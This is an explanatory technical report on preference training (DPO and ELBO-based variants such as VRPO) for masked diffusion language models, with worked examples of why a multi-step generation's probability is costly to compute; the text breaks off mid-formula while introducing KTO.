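# Preference alignment for diffusion language models: estimating the probability of a multi-step generation

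## What does preference training need, and how does a diffusion language model write?

Preference alignment is the stage of training that uses comparisons between answers to teach a language model to give the kind of answer people prefer. Its standard methods were developed for autoregressive models, which write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time from left to right. A diffusion language model instead starts from a response made up entirely of masked tokens, which are blank placeholders, and fills them in over several steps, often several at once and not in reading order. The standard methods need to know how probable a model makes a given response, which can be calculated with little extra computation for an autoregressive model but is harder to calculate for a diffusion language model. Most of the research on this problem dates from 2025 and 2026.

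### Learning from pairs of responses

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train a pre-trained model on example conversations until it answers questions instead of continuing text. They then train it on preferences, partly because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an excellent one. Each preference example is a triple of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻.

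To learn from such choices, researchers need an assumption about what produces them. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons. It gives every response a hidden score r(x, y), the reward, and makes the chance that a person picks one response over another depend only on the difference between the two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

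Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Using a single scale simplifies people's preferences. For example, it cannot represent a group in which most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A.

The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to maximise

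E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

π_θ is the policy, the model being trained, and π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen copy that is usually the fine-tuned model from which training started. The KL divergence is the average of log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over responses the policy generates. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and β sets how strongly that divergence is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards text unlike any the reward model was trained to score, or produce only a handful of high-scoring answers.

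Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, rests on a short derivation. For any reward, the policy that maximises the objective above has a known form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

In words: start from the reference policy's probabilities, multiply each by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by Z(x) so that the total comes to one. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which makes it far too expensive to compute. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

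r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

and the awkward term depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so β log Z(x) drops out. The probability of a human choice now depends on two language models and nothing else. Put the trainable policy π_θ in the place of π*, look for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, and the DPO loss for one pair follows:

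loss = −log σ( β · { log [π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − log [π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] } )

The quantity inside σ is the preference score: β times the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose β is 0.1. The policy assigns the preferred response a log-probability of −40, and the reference assigns it −42. For the rejected response, the policy assigns −35 and the reference −34. The log-ratios are +2 and −1, so the preference score is 0.3 and the loss is 0.55. The loss has fallen from 0.69 at the start of training, when the policy and reference were identical and the score was zero. The policy still makes the rejected response about 150 times more probable than the preferred one, but this doesn't affect the loss, which depends only on how far each response's log-probability has moved relative to the reference.

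Each training update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the update also depends on the preference score, and is largest for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting. An error in a log-ratio therefore distorts training by changing how much a pair affects the model.

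### Why autoregressive models get the log-ratios cheaply

For an autoregressive model, the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so the log-probability is a sum:

log π(y | x) = Σᵢ log π(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

A model needs 500 forward passes (runs of the network) to write a 500-token response, because each token has to exist before the model can predict the next, but it needs only one pass to score a finished response. One pass is enough because of causal attention, which lets each position in the network see only itself and the positions before it. When the whole response goes in at once, the network outputs at every position the same prediction it would have made there while writing. Scoring then only requires picking out the probability of each token that actually occurs, as *dTRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains.

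A preference pair therefore requires four forward passes, one for each of the two responses under both the policy and the reference policy. The reference policy never changes, so developers can compute its two passes in advance. This low compute requirement has helped make DPO a routine training stage. For autoregressive models, Zhang and colleagues describe a fairly settled sequence of supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs.

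All this works because a finished left-to-right text includes every intermediate stage of its generation. For example, the first ten tokens are the text the model used to generate the eleventh. A finished response from a diffusion language model doesn't show the intermediate stages that led to it.

### Masking and unmasking

The name "diffusion" comes from image generators, which learn to turn noise into pictures by reversing a process that adds noise step by step. For text, researchers tried several kinds of noise, including replacing words with random ones. In *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) trace how masking became the most common choice in openly released models. In this report, "diffusion language model" always means the masked kind.

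The forward process adds noise to a text as time t runs from 0 to 1. At time t, each token of the original text is masked with probability t, independently of the others, so the text is intact at t = 0 and fully masked at t = 1. To train the network, developers draw a random t, mask a text accordingly, and have the network predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones. Because the masked share varies from almost nothing to everything, rather than staying fixed as in older masked language models such as BERT, the network also learns to begin from a fully masked text.

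The trained network takes in a state, meaning a prompt and its partly masked response, and returns a probability, μ(token | state), for each token in the vocabulary at every masked position. The network has no causal restriction, so its prediction for a masked position can use the words on both sides. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the network does not need the time t as an input, because the visible words already carry all the information that matters for the prediction.

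Generation runs the clock backwards. It starts from a fully masked response at t = 1 and moves in unmasking steps from a time t to an earlier time s. In each step:

- A position that already holds a token keeps it.
- A masked position stays masked with probability s/t.
- A masked position receives the token v with probability (t − s)/t × μ(v | state).

The fraction follows from the forward process, in which a token is masked with probability t at time t and with probability s at the earlier time s. When generation steps back from t to s, a share s/t of the masked tokens should therefore stay masked, and the remaining (t − s)/t should be filled in. Some papers allow other masking schedules, where α(t) is the probability that a token is still intact at time t. The chance of filling in a masked token is then (α(s) − α(t)) / (1 − α(t)), as in the survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion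 Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Setting α(t) = 1 − t gives (t − s)/t again.

### Which tokens come first

For example, a model might answer the prompt "When does the train leave?" with "The train leaves at nine tonight", which is six tokens if each word counts as one. With three equal steps, the clock goes from 1 to 2/3, to 1/3, to 0. In the first step, each of the six positions has a one-in-three chance of getting its word, so two words appear on average. In the second step, each position still without a word has a one-in-two chance, and in the last step all the remaining positions get their words.

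Random unmasking, which the formula prescribes, selects positions by chance. The first step might fill in the second and fifth positions, so the model has to predict "train" and "nine" from the prompt alone. "Train" is easy to guess, but the hour is nearly a blind guess, and the model cannot change it later because tokens in this kind of diffusion stay fixed once they are filled in.

Confidence-based unmasking first fills in the positions where the network is most confident. Suppose the network's best guesses at the start have probabilities of 0.97 for "The", 0.95 for "train", 0.85 for "leaves", 0.6 for "at", and about 0.2 for each of the last two words. With a quota of two tokens per step, the model writes "The train", then "leaves at", and then the last two words together. Because it chooses those two words independently, it can produce "noon tonight" when the likely endings are "nine tonight"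 and "noon tomorrow".

A variant replaces the quota with a threshold. The model fills in every position where its best guess has a probability above, say, 0.9. If no position qualifies, it fills in the one it is most certain about. *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* and other 2026 papers describe this rule for Fast-dLLM v2, one of the models discussed below.

*The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (2026) defines the confidence of a position as the largest value of μ(v | state) over all tokens v. In the train example, the threshold would make the model write "nine" alone and run again before choosing "tonight". The sentence would take four steps instead of three, but the clash would be much less likely.

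Confidence-based unmasking departs from the theory by filling in the positions where the network is most certain, rather than choosing positions by a coin flip with probability (t − s)/t. Developers use it because it often works better. Nie and colleagues tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, generating 512-token responses in 256 steps. Their base model solved 52.3% of the problems with random unmasking and 64.7% with confidence-based unmasking. After the model was fine-tuned on conversations, the same change reduced accuracy from 72.0% to 12.9%.

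The cause was the padding used in fine-tuning. The developers had filled up short responses with end-of-text markers, so the model learned to predict these markers very readily. Confidence-based unmasking then put far too many of them into the response. Dividing the response into blocks of 32 tokens and finishing each block before starting the next, with confidence-based unmasking inside each block, raised accuracy to 73.8%. The unmasking schedule can therefore matter more than most changes to the training.

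### The models

Four models, or families of models, recur in the research on preference training.

| Model | Parameters | Starting point | Text used for diffusion training | Span the model fills in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 8 billion | None (trained from scratch) | 2.3 trillion tokens | Whole response |
| Dream | 7 billion | Qwen2.5-7B | 580 billion tokens | Whole response |
| Fast-dLLM v2 | 1.5 and 7 billion | Qwen2.5-Instruct | About 1 billion tokens | Blocks of 32 tokens |
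| SDAR | 1.7 to 30 billion | Qwen3 | 50 billion tokens | Blocks of 4 to 64 tokens |

LLaDA, by Nie and colleagues, made diffusion language models credible at 8 billion parameters. The base model scored about as well overall as Meta's autoregressive LLaMA3 8B. LLaDA also depended less on reading order. When asked for the line before a given line of a famous Chinese poem, the fine-tuned model was right 42.4% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-4o, although GPT-4o was far ahead when asked for the line after (82.7% against 48.8%).

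In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) started with the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive model from Alibaba, and trained it further to fill in masks. Dream kept most of Qwen2.5's ability and did much better on puzzles with many constraints, solving 81% of small Sudoku grids, compared with 21% for Qwen2.5.

LLaDA and Dream treat the response as one long span. Even when LLaDA generates in blocks, its network attends to the masked positions in later blocks. Block-wise models build the division into the network, so each block attends only to itself and the blocks before it. Because finished blocks no longer change, the model can store and reuse its intermediate results for them, as autoregressive models do. The long-span design doesn't allow exact reuse, which makes it slow in practice.

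The block-wise layout is also closer to what an autoregressive model already does, so conversion takes little compute. *Fast-dLLM v2* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) converted the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in about 12 hours on 64 Nvidia A100 chips, and reports up to 2.5 times the speed of ordinary autoregressive generation at comparable accuracy. *SDAR* (Cheng, Bian and colleagues, 2025) converted the newer Qwen3 models. Its 30-billion-parameter version scored 82.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 91.4% on GSM8K. An autoregressive version with the same extra training scored 82.2% and 92.7%.

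The SDAR scores in these comparisons come from generating blocks of four tokens in four steps, or one token per step, which gives none of the speedup expected from parallel writing. Wu and colleagues also turned off parallel filling for their benchmarks unless they said otherwise. Larger models seem to lose less accuracy when generation is faster. Cheng and colleagues found that their largest model lost little accuracy with a confidence threshold of 0.9, while their small models did worse once blocks were longer than four tokens.

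It is less clear whether training a diffusion language model from scratch is worthwhile. Nie and colleagues found that LLaDA performed about as well as autoregressive models trained on the same data, though at the larger scales the models differed somewhat in size. Cheng and colleagues ran a more closely controlled comparison of two 2-billion-parameter models with the same architecture, trained on the same trillion tokens. The autoregressive model scored much higher on MATH, a set of competition problems (29.9% against 12.6%), and on the programming test HumanEval (42.1% against 21.3%), but only slightly higher on GSM8K. The way the diffusion model wrote its answers may explain part of the gap, since converting it to generate text in blocks nearly doubled its MATH score.

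### Where diffusion language models stand

By late 2026, diffusion language models have grown much larger but have not caught up with the best autoregressive models. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled them to 100 billion parameters. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) trained a successor to LLaDA of the same size on 12 trillion tokens, and the fine-tuned version gained 14.5 points on MATH and 16.5 on HumanEval. Still, Zhang and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that current diffusion models lag behind the leading autoregressive ones, and Ma and colleagues, in their October survey, call them a promising alternative. Their commercial appeal is speed. Yu and colleagues cite about 1,000 tokens per second, roughly ten times the autoregressive rate, for Inception Labs' Mercury and Google's Gemini Diffusion, though those are the developers' figures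 from 2025.

Some of the gap in quality appears after pre-training. Before fine-tuning, Dream scores 77.2% on GSM8K and 39.6% on MATH, close to Qwen2.5-7B's 78.9% and 41.1%. After fine-tuning, Ye and colleagues report 81.0% and 39.2% for Dream, against 91.6% and 75.5% for Qwen2.5. Dream had received only supervised fine-tuning, while Qwen2.5 had also gone through reinforcement learning. The two models were also fine-tuned on different data, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference is due to reinforcement learning. But it gives developers of diffusion language models a strong reason to want the later stages of training, which need the log-ratios.

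## Why can the probability of a response not be computed in one pass?

An autoregressive model can build a given response in only one way, from the first token to the last, but a diffusion language model can reach the same response by many routes, and its network makes different predictions along each. To compute the probability of the response, developers would have to run the network on every state along every route.

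### Generation as a series of decisions

Zhang and colleagues describe generation as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of making one decision after another. "Markov" means that each decision depends only on the current state.

- The state is the partly masked response, together with the number of steps left.
- The action is the choice of the next state, which settles which positions the model fills in and with which tokens.
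- The chosen state then becomes the current one, with no further element of chance.
- The process starts from a fully masked response and ends after T steps with a finished one.

The trajectory τ is the whole sequence of states, from τ_T (fully masked) to τ₀ (finished). Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

π(τ | x) = ∏ₜ π(τₜ₋₁ | τₜ, x), for t = T, …, 1

Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026), in *DUEL*, split each step into a choice of positions and a prediction of tokens:

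π(τₜ₋₁ | τₜ, x) = P(positions chosen | τₜ) × ∏ᵢ μ(token i | τₜ), over the newly unmasked tokens i

The model draws all the tokens of one step independently, so their probabilities multiply. For an autoregressive model, the choice of position always has probability 1, so only the token probabilities affect the result.

Some papers leave out the choice of positions for diffusion models too. In *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models*, Raajesh, Shah and colleagues (2026) construct a small case in which changing the model to improve the unmasking order would increase the reward. The gradient of the token probabilities is zero in that direction, so training on them alone would never find the improvement.

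### One trajectory or all of them

The DPO loss contains the probability of the response, which is a different quantity. It is a sum over every trajectory that ends in that response:

π(y | x) = Σ π(τ | x), over all τ that end in y

Papers often don't distinguish between the two, partly because they write both as π_θ. If every step fills in at least one token, a two-token response has three trajectories: first token then second, second then first, or both together. A three-token response has 13, and a ten-token response has more than 100 million.

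When a model trains on its own outputs, developers can avoid the sum over trajectories. Raajesh and colleagues explain that the average reward over responses equals the average reward over trajectories, so the probability of each sampled trajectory is enough to calculate a correct gradient. Preference pairs are harder to use because the annotator compared two finished texts, often written by a different model, and there is no recorded trajectory to score.

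Zhang and colleagues replace responses with trajectories in the DPO derivation. This is justified for the ideal policy if the reward depends only on the finished text and the KL penalty applies to trajectories. The ideal policy then multiplies the reference probability of each trajectory ending in y by the same factor, exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Summing over these trajectories leaves the factor unchanged, so the log-ratio of any one of them equals the log-ratio of the response. This equality holds only for the ideal policy, and during training the two log-ratios can differ, as they do in the example below.

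### Why the finished text gives the wrong predictions

Computing a response's probability requires the network's prediction for each word from the partly masked state in which the model generated it. A single pass over the finished response, which is enough for an autoregressive model, doesn't provide these predictions. Diffusion networks don't use causal attention to hide later words, so the output for the second word would depend on that word and everything after it. The network is also trained to predict only masked tokens, and a finished response has none.

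Developers could mask each word in turn and leave the rest visible. The network would then predict each word without seeing it, but would still use words that the model generated later.

*d2* (Wang, Turok and colleagues, 2025) shows when a single pass can recover the probabilities along a whole trajectory. The method places a second, fully masked copy of the response after the finished one and restricts which positions can attend to which. In both copies, each position attends only to itself and to the finished words that the model wrote before filling in that position. The probabilities are exact if the model followed the same restrictions during generation.

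A single pass does not give the true probability of a LLaDA response, because LLaDA's masked positions attend to each other and its internal representation of a finished word changes whenever another word appears. Wang and colleagues had LLaDA answer GSM8K questions and compared the true log-probability of its trajectories with the single-pass result. The true value averaged −0.128 per token and the single-pass value −3.051, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 88% and 5%. Developers can prevent both behaviors in any masked model during generation, but a model trained without these restrictions may write worse text.

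### What an exact calculation costs

Without those restrictions, scoring a trajectory takes one forward pass per unmasking step. A 512-token response filled in one token at a time needs 512 passes for each model. DPO needs four log-probabilities per preference pair, so the total is 2,048 passes, compared with 4 for an autoregressive model. Filling in two tokens per step would halve the number. Developers could also compute the reference model's log-probabilities in advance if they fixed the trajectories, but training would still need 1,024 passes through the policy each time it used the pair.

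Zhang and colleagues trained on 500,000 preference pairs in about five hours on 64 A100 chips, using four passes per pair. With 512 times as many passes, the same run would take about 15 weeks if the time grew in proportion. Turok and colleagues timed exact scoring on a model with only 110 million parameters. Each 1,024-token text took 1,024 passes and 11.2 seconds, while a single pass took less than a hundredth of a second.

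These figures are for one trajectory. If the model fills in one token at a time, a 512-token response has 512! possible orders, a number with 1,167 digits. Many orders pass through the same partly masked states, so a calculation could run the network once per state instead of repeating the work for every order. But there are about 10¹⁵⁴ such states, which is still far too many to compute.

Block-wise models greatly reduce the number of states because only one block is partly masked at a time. With blocks of 32 tokens, there are about 69 billion states. With blocks of four, there are only 1,920, so the full sum can be computed, but it still takes far too much computation for routine training.

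### A two-token example

Suppose the prompt is "Which country won the match?" and the response is "New Zealand", with each word counting as one token. The two models make these predictions (the numbers are invented):

| State | Predicted word | Policy | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both words masked | "New" in first position | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both words masked | "Zealand" in second position | 0.4 | 0.4 |
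| "New" visible | "Zealand" in second position | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| "Zealand" visible | "New" in first position | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Training has left the opening guesses unchanged and strengthened the link between the two words. The probability of the response then depends on how the calculation treats the order:

| Calculation | Policy | Reference | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "New" first | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.470 |
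| "Zealand" first | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.588 |
| Random order, one word at a time | 0.38 | 0.225 | 0.524 |
| Both words at once | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0 |
| Each word masked in turn | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 1.058 |

The first two rows give the probability of the words for a given order. The order is random, and each of the two orders has probability 1/2, so the policy's two trajectories have probabilities of 0.20 and 0.18. Their sum, 0.38, is the probability of the response. The same calculation gives 0.225 for the reference, so the log-ratio is log(0.38 / 0.225) = 0.524.

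Filling in both words at once gives 0.20 under both models. This is the correct probability if the model writes both words in one step, but if it writes them one at a time, the one-step estimate misses everything the model has learned. If the estimate for the rejected response hadn't changed either, the preference score would be zero and the loss would still be 0.69, as it was at the start of training. Masking each word in turn overestimates the log-ratio by a factor of about two, because each word is predicted with the other one visible.

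In probability theory, the chance of "New" times the chance of "Zealand" given "New" must equal the chance of "Zealand" times the chance of "New" given "Zealand". The network's two orders disagree because it learns each of these predictions separately. Ben-Hamu, Gat and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking*, point out that training does not force these predictions to be consistent, and that a network with limited capacity and data will not learn them perfectly. With a perfect network, every one-at-a-time order would give the same answer, so developers would need to score only one order instead of summing over all 512!. Scoring that one order would still take 512 passes.

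### How the decoder changes the probability

The decoder is the procedure that applies a schedule and turns the network's predictions into text. With random unmasking, "New Zealand" has a probability of 0.38 under the policy. With confidence-based unmasking, if "New" and "Zealand" are the network's best guesses, the decoder always starts with the first position, where the network's confidence is higher (0.5 versus 0.4). The response then has a probability of 0.40.

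If a fixed rule chooses the positions, only one trajectory can lead to a given response. Turok and colleagues use this fact to calculate response probabilities exactly. They replay generation by running the network on the fully masked text, using the rule to choose positions, filling those positions with the response's actual tokens instead of sampling, and repeating. The trajectory and the response have the same probability, so the sum of the token log-probabilities along the way is the log-probability of the response. The calculation takes one pass per step.

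The method doesn't work if the decoder picks positions partly at random, because many trajectories then remain possible. Developers can still calculate the probability of a single trajectory if they know the probability of each choice. *dUltra* (2025) adds a component to the model that gives every masked position an explicit probability of being filled in, so developers can compute the probability of each sampled trajectory.

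The choice of decoder can greatly change a text's score. Turok and colleagues scored the same 1,000 texts with the same small block-wise model under several decoders. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. With one token per step, perplexity was 21.5 for left-to-right unmasking and 22.0 for confidence-based unmasking. With eight tokens per step, it rose to 240 and 165, respectively. The number of tokens per step had a much larger effect than the order, and left-to-right unmasking was better with one token per step but worse with eight.

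On reasoning tasks, the order in which positions are filled can have a large effect by itself. In *Scheduling Thoughts*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small component to choose which position LLaDA should fill in next, without changing LLaDA itself, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 64% to 76%. The probability that LLaDA gives a response therefore means little unless the decoder is specified.

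Confidence-based unmasking also complicates the comparison with the reference policy, because each model's confidence determines the order in which it writes tokens. Suppose training had also raised the policy's initial probability of "Zealand" from 0.4 to 0.6. The policy would now write "Zealand" first, while the reference would still write "New" first. Both models would assign the response a nonzero probability (0.54 and 0.25), but the reference would assign the policy's trajectory a probability of zero, so computing the log-ratio for that trajectory would require dividing by zero. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by fixing the positions and comparing the two models' token predictions there.

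### What an estimator has to trade off

Exact scoring requires too much computation for routine training, so developers use estimates. An estimate can be biased, meaning wrong on average, or have high variance, meaning that it changes a lot from one random draw to the next. Estimates also differ in how many forward passes they take and whether they use the states that the decoder visits.

The "New Zealand" example shows how these properties pull against each other. With confidence-based unmasking and the original numbers, the true log-ratio is 0.470:

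| Estimate | Passes per model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps, in the decoder's order | 2 | 0.470 |
| One step chosen at random, then doubled | 1 | 0 or 0.940 |
| Both words at once | 1 | 0 |
| Both steps, in a random order | 2 | 0.470 or 0.588 |

Estimating from one randomly chosen step is unbiased, since the two possible estimates, 0 and 0.940, average to the true value of 0.470, but neither is close to it. All of the policy's improvement is in the second step, so the estimate either misses it or doubles it. Predicting both words at once removes the variance but always gives a wrong value.

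Reducing the variance of the estimate can improve training even when the number of passes stays the same. He, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2026), in *See Every Block Once*, trained LLaDA by reinforcement learning, dividing each response into four blocks. The usual estimator draws a block at random four times, so it has a 91% chance of missing at least one. Their alternative evaluates each block exactly once, which gives the same average with lower variance. It raised mean accuracy on five benchmarks from 50.1% to 62.9%, with gains ranging from about 2 points on HumanEval to 30 on Sudoku.

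A separate problem is that an estimator may use states the decoder never reaches. If it masks words at random, it will sometimes leave only "Zealand" visible, which never happens with this decoder. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* that such mismatches make the training signal unreliable. Following the decoder through every state would avoid them, but they estimate that this would take about 256 passes for a typical reasoning response. They instead evaluate only a few of the states the decoder visited, favouring the steps where the model was least certain.

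## Can a lower bound stand in for the probability?

Many preference-training methods for diffusion language models replace the log-probability of a response with its evidence lower bound (ELBO), which can come close to the log-probability but never exceeds it. Estimating the ELBO takes only a few forward passes, and the code already exists because pre-training maximises the ELBO. But the DPO loss subtracts log-probabilities from one another and pushes some of them down. Using lower bounds instead doesn't guarantee that the differences are accurate or that the log-probabilities fall when their bounds do.

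### Averaging logarithms instead of probabilities

Suppose a model fills in one token at a time in random order, so that all L! orders of an L-token response are equally likely. Let p(o) be the product of the token probabilities along one order o. The probability of the response is the average of p(o) over all orders, so

log π(y | x) = log [average of p(o)]

The ELBO reverses the two operations and takes the logarithm before averaging:

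ELBO(y | x) = average of log p(o)

The policy gave "New Zealand" a probability of 0.40 under one order and 0.36 under the other. The log of their average is −0.968, and the average of their logs is −0.969. The average of the logs can never exceed the log of the average, because the logarithm's curve bends downwards (Jensen's inequality).

The reversal helps because the logarithm turns each product into a sum with one term per token. Developers can estimate an average of sums by sampling a few of the terms, whereas computing a product requires every factor along the order.

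To see which terms to sample, consider the moment when l tokens are still masked. A random order is equally likely to pass through any of the states with l masked tokens, and the next token to appear is equally likely to be any of those l. On average, then, this step contributes the mean log-probability of the masked tokens. The ELBO adds up these contributions for every l from 1 to L, which is the same as L times their average. This gives the estimator used in practice:

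1. Draw l at random from 1 to L.
2. Mask l of the L tokens at random.
3. Run the network once and add up log μ(token | state) over all the masked tokens.
4. Multiply the total by L/l.

The two-token example has only three possible masks:

| Masked words | Chance | Policy | Reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/2 | log 0.5 + log 0.4 = −1.609 | −1.609 | 0 |
| "Zealand" only | 1/4 | 2 × log 0.8 = −0.446 | 2 × log 0.5 = −1.386 | 0.940 |
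| "New" only | 1/4 | 2 × log 0.9 = −0.211 | 2 × log 0.5 = −1.386 | 1.176 |
| Average | | −0.969 | −1.498 | 0.529 |

The average is the ELBO, as it should be, but no single mask gives a value near it.

*SPG* (Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues, 2025) derives the same bound by comparing generation with its reverse, in which random masking gradually hides the response. Both processes choose positions with the same probabilities, so those probabilities cancel and only the token predictions remain. This version draws a time t, masks each token with probability t, and multiplies by 1/t instead of L/l.

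The two versions agree on average, but Zhu, Wang and colleagues (*LLaDA 1.5*, 2025) prefer to fix the number of masked tokens because the estimate is less noisy. With a 100-token response and t = 0.01, for example, the other version masks one token on average, but 37% of the time it masks none and returns zero.

The bound applies to a model that unmasks one token at a time in random order. If the decoder writes "New Zealand" in a single step, the log-probability is −1.609, well below the ELBO of −0.969. If it always writes "Zealand" first, the log-probability is −1.022, also below the ELBO. For the decoders that developers use, the ELBO is therefore an approximation that can be too high or too low.

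### Four noisy estimates in one loss

Zhu and colleagues built LLaDA 1.5 with a method they call Variance-Reduced Preference Optimization (VRPO). It keeps the DPO loss and replaces each of the four log-probabilities with an ELBO:

preference score = β · { [ELBO_θ(y⁺) − ELBO_ref(y⁺)] − [ELBO_θ(y⁻) − ELBO_ref(y⁻)] }

Each ELBO is an estimate from random masks, so the score is noisy. The noise has mean zero, but it still biases the loss because the loss applies −log σ, a nonlinear function, to the score.

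Suppose the true score for a pair is 2, and the estimate is equally likely to be 0 or 4. The correct loss is 0.127. The two possible losses are 0.693 and 0.018, which average 0.356, almost three times the correct value. The weight DPO gives the pair should be 0.12 but averages 0.26, so training gives too much weight to a pair the policy already ranks correctly.

Zhu and colleagues prove two bounds on these errors, averaged over the preference pairs:

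- The bias in the loss is at most the standard deviation of the estimated score.
- The extra variance in the loss is at most four times the variance of the estimated score.

Both follow from the slope of log σ, which always lies between 0 and 1. An error in the score therefore changes the loss by at most its own size, and the average size of an error is at most the standard deviation.

These are worst-case limits. The factor of four comes from a step in the proof that splits the error into two parts, and a shorter argument brings it down to one. Because the curvature of log σ is at most 1/4, the bias also can't exceed one-eighth of the score's variance. This limit is tighter whenever the standard deviation is below 8. In the example, the variance is 4, the limit is 0.5, and the actual bias is 0.23.

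### Three ways to reduce the noise

Since the score's variance limits both errors, Zhu and colleagues look for ways to reduce it without changing the score's average.

Averaging the ELBO estimate over n random masks divides its variance by n. LLaDA 1.5 uses eight masks, so each preference pair takes 32 forward passes, eight times as many as for an autoregressive model but far fewer than exact scoring would need. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the whole preference stage takes less than 0.5% of the compute used for pre-training.

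**One mask per time step.** A developer with eight samples could draw eight values of t and one mask for each, or two values of t and four masks for each. The variance of the ELBO estimate is

V_time / (number of time steps) + V_mask / (number of samples)

V_time is the variance from the choice of t, and V_mask is the variance from the choice of mask once t is fixed. Drawing extra masks at the same t reduces only V_mask, so drawing a new t for every sample is best.

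The policy and the reference policy can score a response with the same random masks. If a mask hides the hard words, both ELBO estimates come out low, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of the error. At the start of training the two models are identical, so shared masks give a log-ratio of exactly zero, while separate masks would add random noise to it. In the "New Zealand" example, where the models already differ, sharing the mask lowers the variance of the estimated log-ratio from 0.43 to 0.29.

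Zhu and colleagues call this third technique antithetic sampling. Statisticians usually use that name for pairing draws whose errors tend to have opposite signs, which reduces the noise in a sum. Using the same draws on both sides of a subtraction is known as common random numbers.

### Does less noise make a better model?

Zhu and colleagues compared six sampling settings. The last column is for Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests on which a language model judges the answers.

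| Samples | Time steps × masks | Shared masks | Score variance | Gradient variance | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 1 × 4 | Yes | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 4 | 2 × 2 | Yes | 4.7 | 2.5 | 82.3 | 48.8 | 13.4 |
| 4 | 4 × 1 | Yes | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 8 | 8 × 1 | Yes | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
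| 4 | 4 × 1 | No | 2,183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

When the models share masks, GSM8K accuracy rises steadily as the score variance falls. Going from one sample to eight cuts the variance from 44.0 to 1.0 and raises accuracy from 80.1% to 83.3%. In theory, eight samples should reduce the variance only eightfold for a fixed policy, so the measurement probably also reflects differences between the trained policies, or a few extreme values.

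The last row doesn't fit the pattern. Without shared masks, the score variance is about a thousand times higher, yet GSM8K falls by only 0.8 points, or about 11 of its 1,319 test problems, and Arena-Hard rises from 13.9 to 15.6, the best result in the table. HumanEval falls to the worst result in the table, but it doesn't follow the score variance closely either. A single sample gave 50.6%, better than two four-sample settings with far lower variance.

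Zhu and colleagues suggest that VRPO improves optimisation, but that benchmark results also depend on how well the model generalises. They speculate that separate masks may expose the model to more varied data.

The gradient suggests another possible explanation. The reference policy is frozen, so its ELBOs don't affect the direction of an update, which depends only on the policy's own estimates. Noise from the reference affects only the weight of each pair, which is always between 0 and 1. When the score has a standard deviation of about 47, the weight is close to 0 or 1, almost at random. Training then effectively skips about half the pairs in each pass. This wastes data and loses DPO's focus on wrongly ranked pairs, but it still moves the model in a useful direction.

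The measured gradient variance fits this account. Without shared masks, it rises about fourfold to 10.6 but stays below the 13.0 of the single-sample setting. GSM8K accuracy also lies between the results for one sample and for four samples with shared masks. Gradient variance therefore seems to be a better guide to quality than score variance, though six settings are too few to establish this.

### Learning from single responses

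Preference pairs are expensive to collect, while many products already record whether a user liked a single answer. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), an existing method for autoregressive models, learns from such labels. It takes its name from the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. If r is the log-ratio of a response and z is the reference point, the KTO loss is

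good response: λ · [1 − σ(β(r − z))]

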